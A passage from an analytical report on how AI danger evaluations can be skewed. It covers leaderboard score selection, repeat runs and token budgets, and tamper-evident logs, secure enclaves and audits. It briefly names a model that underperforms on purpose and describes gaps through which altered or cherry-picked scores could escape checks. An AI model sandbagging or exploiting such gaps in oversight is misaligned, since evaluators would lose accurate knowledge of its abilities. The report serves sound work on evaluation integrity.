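for two or more versions that are equally good on average. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

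Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test as many versions as the site had room for, and that picking the best version before release is good for users.

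The gap between the identical copies was noise, as Arena says, but a developer that publishes the higher score benefits from that noise. If the reported margins of about 21 points either way are 95% intervals, publishing the higher score from two identical copies would add about six points on average.

The size of the advantage with many versions is much less certain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena fairly objected that these figures depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

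New votes do not remove every advantage of private testing, because a developer can still train on the prompts it collected. Singh and colleagues collected 19.4% of the prompts with three versions on the site, compared with 5.9% with one.

They asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of versions each developer could test at once, for instance at three. Arena has done neither. Its current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version partway through.

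Arena now marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. In its reply, it had planned to mark a score as provisional only if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A developer that wants a score on launch day must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Once Arena starts testing a publicly released model, it finishes the test and publishes the score.

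Arena relies on new data to correct the effects of selection. That suits a website with a constant supply of voters, but a laboratory has a limited number of unseen hacking tasks and cannot wait until public release to check a low danger score. The closest equivalent is a final run on reserved tasks, after the developer has chosen its model snapshot and before anyone decides on release.

### When a repeat reveals more ability

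Some repeats produce a different score because they measure more of what the model can do. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) improved a model's performance by up to 59% by raising its budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. If that percentage is relative to the original score, a 59% gain would raise a score of 34 to 54, crossing the threshold in the invented test with the same snapshot and tasks.

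AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in hacking and software engineering, the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

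The effect also shows up across whole sets of tasks. When AISI raised the token budget for its narrower hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models' estimated time horizon at 80% reliability rose from about two hours to 14. An evaluator who repeated the test at the smaller budget and averaged the runs would have grown more confident in the two-hour figure.

Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. A developer that keeps last year's budget so that scores are comparable may underestimate how much more dangerous the new model is. It could run the test at the old budget for the comparison and at a much larger one for the safety decision.

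A tester could always use more tokens, so there has to be some limit. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking where extra tokens stop helping models solve harder tasks. On HealthBench, the set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that scores can also level off because the test gives a model no useful way to use more tokens. An evaluator should rule that out before concluding that the model has reached the limit of its ability.

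Another possible limit is what an attacker would pay. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, where possible. If a model breaks into a system in only 5% of attempts, at $50 an attempt, each break-in costs $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI also warns that testing with far more resources than an attacker would have can make a danger look more likely or more severe than it is.

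### Rules for repeat runs

The four main remedies are to fix the number of runs beforehand, report every run, use the highest credible score for dangerous abilities, and have someone else approve repeats. The choice of which score to report can matter more than the number of runs. In the table, two hypothetical models each get five runs of 100 new tasks. One model's true solve rate is 55%, which is over the threshold, and the other's is 45%.

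| Score used for the decision | Chance that the 55% model appears safe | Chance that the 45% model appears dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of five | 51% | Almost zero |
| First run only | 13% | 18% |
| Average of all five | 1% | 1% |
| Highest of five | Almost zero | 64% |

Evaluators who use the highest score will almost never miss the dangerous model, but they will also flag the safe one most of the time. That might be acceptable if a flag only led to a closer look by experts. It would be harder to defend if a single high score due to chance could block a release, and developers would then have a reason to run the test as few times as possible.

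An evaluator should average runs that differ only by chance, then use the highest average across harnesses and budgets. If a model averages 47 with 10 million tokens and 58 with 100 million, the safety decision should be based on 58, provided that an attacker could plausibly use that many tokens. The record should include both figures.

Official guidance and company policy already suggest something close to this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives worst-case statistics as an example of a suitable measure for risk, and averages for typical performance. Similarly, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

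A high score is credible only if it did not come from memorised answers, broken scoring or too much tuning. If an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same tasks and keeps the best one, the score will be partly due to luck. This biases the result upward, whereas a developer looking for a low score would bias it downward. The network therefore recommends tuning on one group of tasks, typically 70–80% of them, and keeping the rest for the final run.

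The evaluator must also decide whether the model gets more than one try at each task. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% matters to an attacker who can keep trying without being caught, while the 15.5% matters to a business that needs reliable repairs. If the developer chooses between these measures after seeing the results, it can move a model above or below a 50% threshold without running anything again.

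Setting the plan in advance prevents that. The network describes preregistration, in which evaluators document, review and approve their experiments before they start setting up the model for testing. For a safety test, the plan should include the number of runs, the budgets, the scoring rule and the faults that would justify a repeat. Some leaderboards already set a minimum number of runs. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, requires at least five public trials of each task.

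A fixed number of runs will not settle every case. If a model's true rate is 51%, the average of five runs with new tasks will fall below 50% about 31% of the time. The plan should include a margin so that a model whose average is 49% does not pass as clearly safe. The developer could treat any result whose confidence interval includes the threshold as "cannot rule out", the phrase OpenAI used for Astra.

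Reporting every run helps when something happens that the plan did not cover. If a developer publishes scores of 57, 49, 56, 54 and 58, readers can see that 49 is unusually low, whereas they may think the model is safe if they see only that score. The network advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why, although a private record is less useful to readers than a published list. Others must also be able to tell if the developer leaves out a run, which is difficult to ensure when the developer controls the computers.

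Having someone other than the evaluator approve a rerun addresses the remaining problem of deciding whether a run was really broken. This reviewer should see the evidence of the fault but not the score. In the invented test, the evaluator could show the reviewer that six tasks lacked a file without revealing whether the model had scored 48 or 52. An inconvenient score then couldn't make the fault seem more serious to the reviewer.

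The approver could be a second team at the evaluator or an impartial arbitrator like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose for disputes over access. A panel inside the developer would be faster but less independent, particularly if the company's leadership appoints it. Waiting for approval also takes time, which evaluators are often short of.

Most repeats could go ahead without approval, as long as the earlier scores stay in the file. A developer should be free to try a bigger budget or a better harness right away, and should need approval only to discard a result. For the six broken tasks, the reviewer would approve discarding the six results, the evaluator would run those tasks again, and the other 94 results would stand.

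## Whether outsiders could detect an altered result

A developer that owns the computers and keeps the only copy of the logs could break any of these rules without outsiders noticing. It could delete the run that scored 58, or change a 52 to a 48 the night before its committee meets. Published change logs don't protect against this, because they list only the changes a company decides to disclose. Cryptography can expose some of this tampering, but detection still depends heavily on auditors and on employees who know the real score.

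### Hashes and logs

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash, and changing one digit in the file changes the hash completely. It should be practically impossible to make a second file with the same hash.

In the invented hacking test, the evaluator could hash the results file as soon as the run ended and send those 64 characters to the developer and a regulator, without revealing the score. If the evaluator later released a file with a score of 48 instead of 52, either of them could see that the hashes didn't match. (The file would need to contain more than the score. Otherwise anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.)

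In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), each log records the version of the code that produced it and whether that code had unsaved changes. The published release lists a hash of every log.

But a hash can only show whether a file has changed since it was hashed. If a developer changes the score before hashing the file, the hash will match the altered score. Outsiders also can't tell from a hash whether there were other runs. A developer with scores of 57, 49, 56, 54 and 58 could hash and publish the 49 and delete the rest.

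An append-only log, to which people can add entries but not remove them, helps with deleted runs. In one common design, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If each entry in the log of evaluation runs includes a hash of the previous entry, an outsider can check whether a run has been removed. If the developer deletes the third run, the hash stored in the fourth entry no longer matches the entry before it. The developer could hide the deletion by recalculating every later hash, so someone outside the company has to keep a recent copy of the latest hash to compare against the log.

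The timing of the entries also matters. The software in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), an experiment that used language models as observers, writes to its log before and after each request to a model. If a developer's harness did the same, a run stopped early because the score looked bad would still leave an opening entry.

None of this reveals a run that was never logged. A developer could run the test on another machine and log the result only if the score was convenient. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping its tasks secret, so that nobody can run them without its help, but that doesn't work for a developer's own tests.

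*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes compute accounting for the strictest audits. Auditors would look for undisclosed activity by tracking how a company uses its computing power. This would probably work better for detecting hidden training runs than for detecting a repeated hacking test, which uses far less computing power.

Someone also has to read the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers ask the public to trust benchmark results without evidence when they release models, and that log analysis should become a normal part of releases. The logs of a hacking test may contain working attacks, which is a good reason not to publish them. The developer could instead publish the log's hash and show the log to an auditor, who could confirm that the two match.

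### Signed test runs

Hashes and logs are only as trustworthy as the computer that produces them. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's operator should not be able to read or change what is running inside. The chip uses a secret key from the factory to sign a statement containing hashes of the software it is running, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

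Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test models in such an enclave:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts up from public software and signs a statement, which both sides check.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's files.
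4. The enclave hashes the model, code and questions, runs the test and produces a single score.
5. It signs a statement linking the score to those hashes and posts it in a public log.

If the developer also serves the released model from an enclave, users can check that the model's hash matches the one in the log. This check would expose a developer that tested one version and released another, as Meta did with Llama 4.

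Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic answers. Amazon's enclaves could not use GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models, so the prototype was very slow:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
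| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, eight cores (same hourly price as the enclave) | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives 21.7 times, but by its own prices that is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. At 1.84 tokens a second, a model would take about two months to use 10 million tokens, the smaller of the two budgets in the British hacking test.

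Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed copy got 51.4% of the general knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. The enclave can certify that the copy came from the full model, but a genuine score for a weakened copy could still make the full model look less dangerous than it is.

Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that a well-configured enclave slowed models by only about 1–3% on up to eight GPUs, though a poorly configured one could slow them by 30–40%. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They did not measure start-up time or the overhead of producing the signed statements, and they did not test whether the enclave was secure. Researchers have found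 several ways to attack earlier enclaves, including some that exploit flaws in how the hardware handles memory.

In 2024 the software nonprofit OpenMined ran a trial enclave test with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced a more realistic trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Staff at AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, tested the model on unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied a second set of prompts.

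The evaluation described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) aimed mainly to keep Google from seeing the prompts and the evaluators from seeing the model, but its signed hashes can also show that nobody swapped the software. The paper acknowledges gaps in this check. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. Google's own services also signed and verified the statement containing the hashes, so anyone who suspected Google of altering a score would have to rely partly on Google to rule it out.

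Trask and colleagues plan to work on these problems and on running a test across many machines, which the largest models would need. They report that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

A signed statement proves that a run took place, but not that it was the only one. A developer could run its own test five times in an enclave and publish the statement it liked best. The design in *Attestable Audits* makes this harder by having the enclave publish a statement when it starts as well as when it finishes. If a run had an opening statement but no result, outsiders could at least ask why.

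A purely mathematical method removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works much like a hash, to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the questions only after that, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the score.

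Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations in the model, on texts of 512 tokens. The method suits tests that score a model's predictions on a fixed text. Proving the result of a hacking task in which the model issues thousands of commands would be far harder.

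### What auditors would need to see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels apply to the whole company, because a sound test of one model can miss a riskier one that only staff use.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
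| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of test logs, computing records, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the samples |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, detailed logs, and internal safety discussions, over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across the company, checks of the hardware, and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

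At AAL-1, an auditor would probably miss a changed score because it mostly takes the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests. That should expose a large change, but not one from 52 to 48 in the invented test, where about 8% of runs would score 48 or lower even if nobody altered the result. To catch a small change, the auditor needs the original log.

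Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Many of them work for organisations that could carry out such audits and so have an interest in demand for them. However, they recommend only AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

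They found that assessments at the end of 2025 fell well short of this. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. System cards often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluators' names, and contracts were rarely public. Evaluators usually assessed one model at one point in time, paid little attention to how the company made decisions, and depended on developers' goodwill.

OpenAI's embedded assessors have more access, but each examines only part of the company's work.

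### Employees who know the real score

For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues also want protected channels, and even bounties, for whistleblowers. An employee who saw a result of 52 before someone changed it to 48 would know that something was wrong without cryptographic evidence.

Anthropic's rule that at least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report makes it harder to hide a false claim. All staff with regular clearance also get a version with minimal redactions, and can object if the public version leaves out too much. But because these employees read a report, not the test logs, most of the 200 would have no reason to doubt an altered score. The rule therefore works best if the 200 include the people who ran the test. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the extra transparency but notes that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

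OpenAI employees can get a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on request, with some limits for highly sensitive information. If the summary includes the relevant score, a tester could compare it with what they remember.

Both companies have a process for reporting breaches of their policies. Anthropic's staff can take a complaint to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on each Risk Report. The board gets quarterly updates on all complaints, including unsubstantiated ones. In March 2026 Anthropic published a separate policy with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally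 whether something is a breach.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Such agreements have been an obstacle to raising them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong one. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

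Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the dangers that worry AI staff are not illegal. Staff who report an altered score could lack protection for the same reason. Publishing the score might violate California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but showing it just to an internal committee might violate only company policy.

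California's SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report critical risks, and requires an anonymous reporting process. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says that once an employee has shown a violation, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards. Someone who finds an altered score may therefore need a lawyer to find out whether the law covers them.

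A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report illegal conduct or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

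New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The portal does not by itself protect the jobs of workers who use it.

### Genuine records of bad tests

A test can be unreliable even when its records are flawless. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, the software hashed every request and response, sealed the finished files and rechecked them for changes. The records from both rounds of the experiment had no engineering defects, but the measurements failed the reliability standard the researchers had set beforehand.

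*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* also found that faults in a test could create false findings about a model, and that changing the test could remove those findings without any change to the model. Hashing the logs would preserve false findings as well as true ones.

An enclave would sign the hypothetical model's score of 52 even though six tasks were impossible and the model had copied four answers. It would also sign the score of a model that did badly on purpose.

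Keeping tasks secret, as private benchmarks do, also leaves the evaluator to find its own mistakes. AVERI's prompts in the Google trial came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. This protected well against memorised answers, but it also meant the prompts were untested. An evaluator could first test such tasks on an open-weight model running on its own computers.
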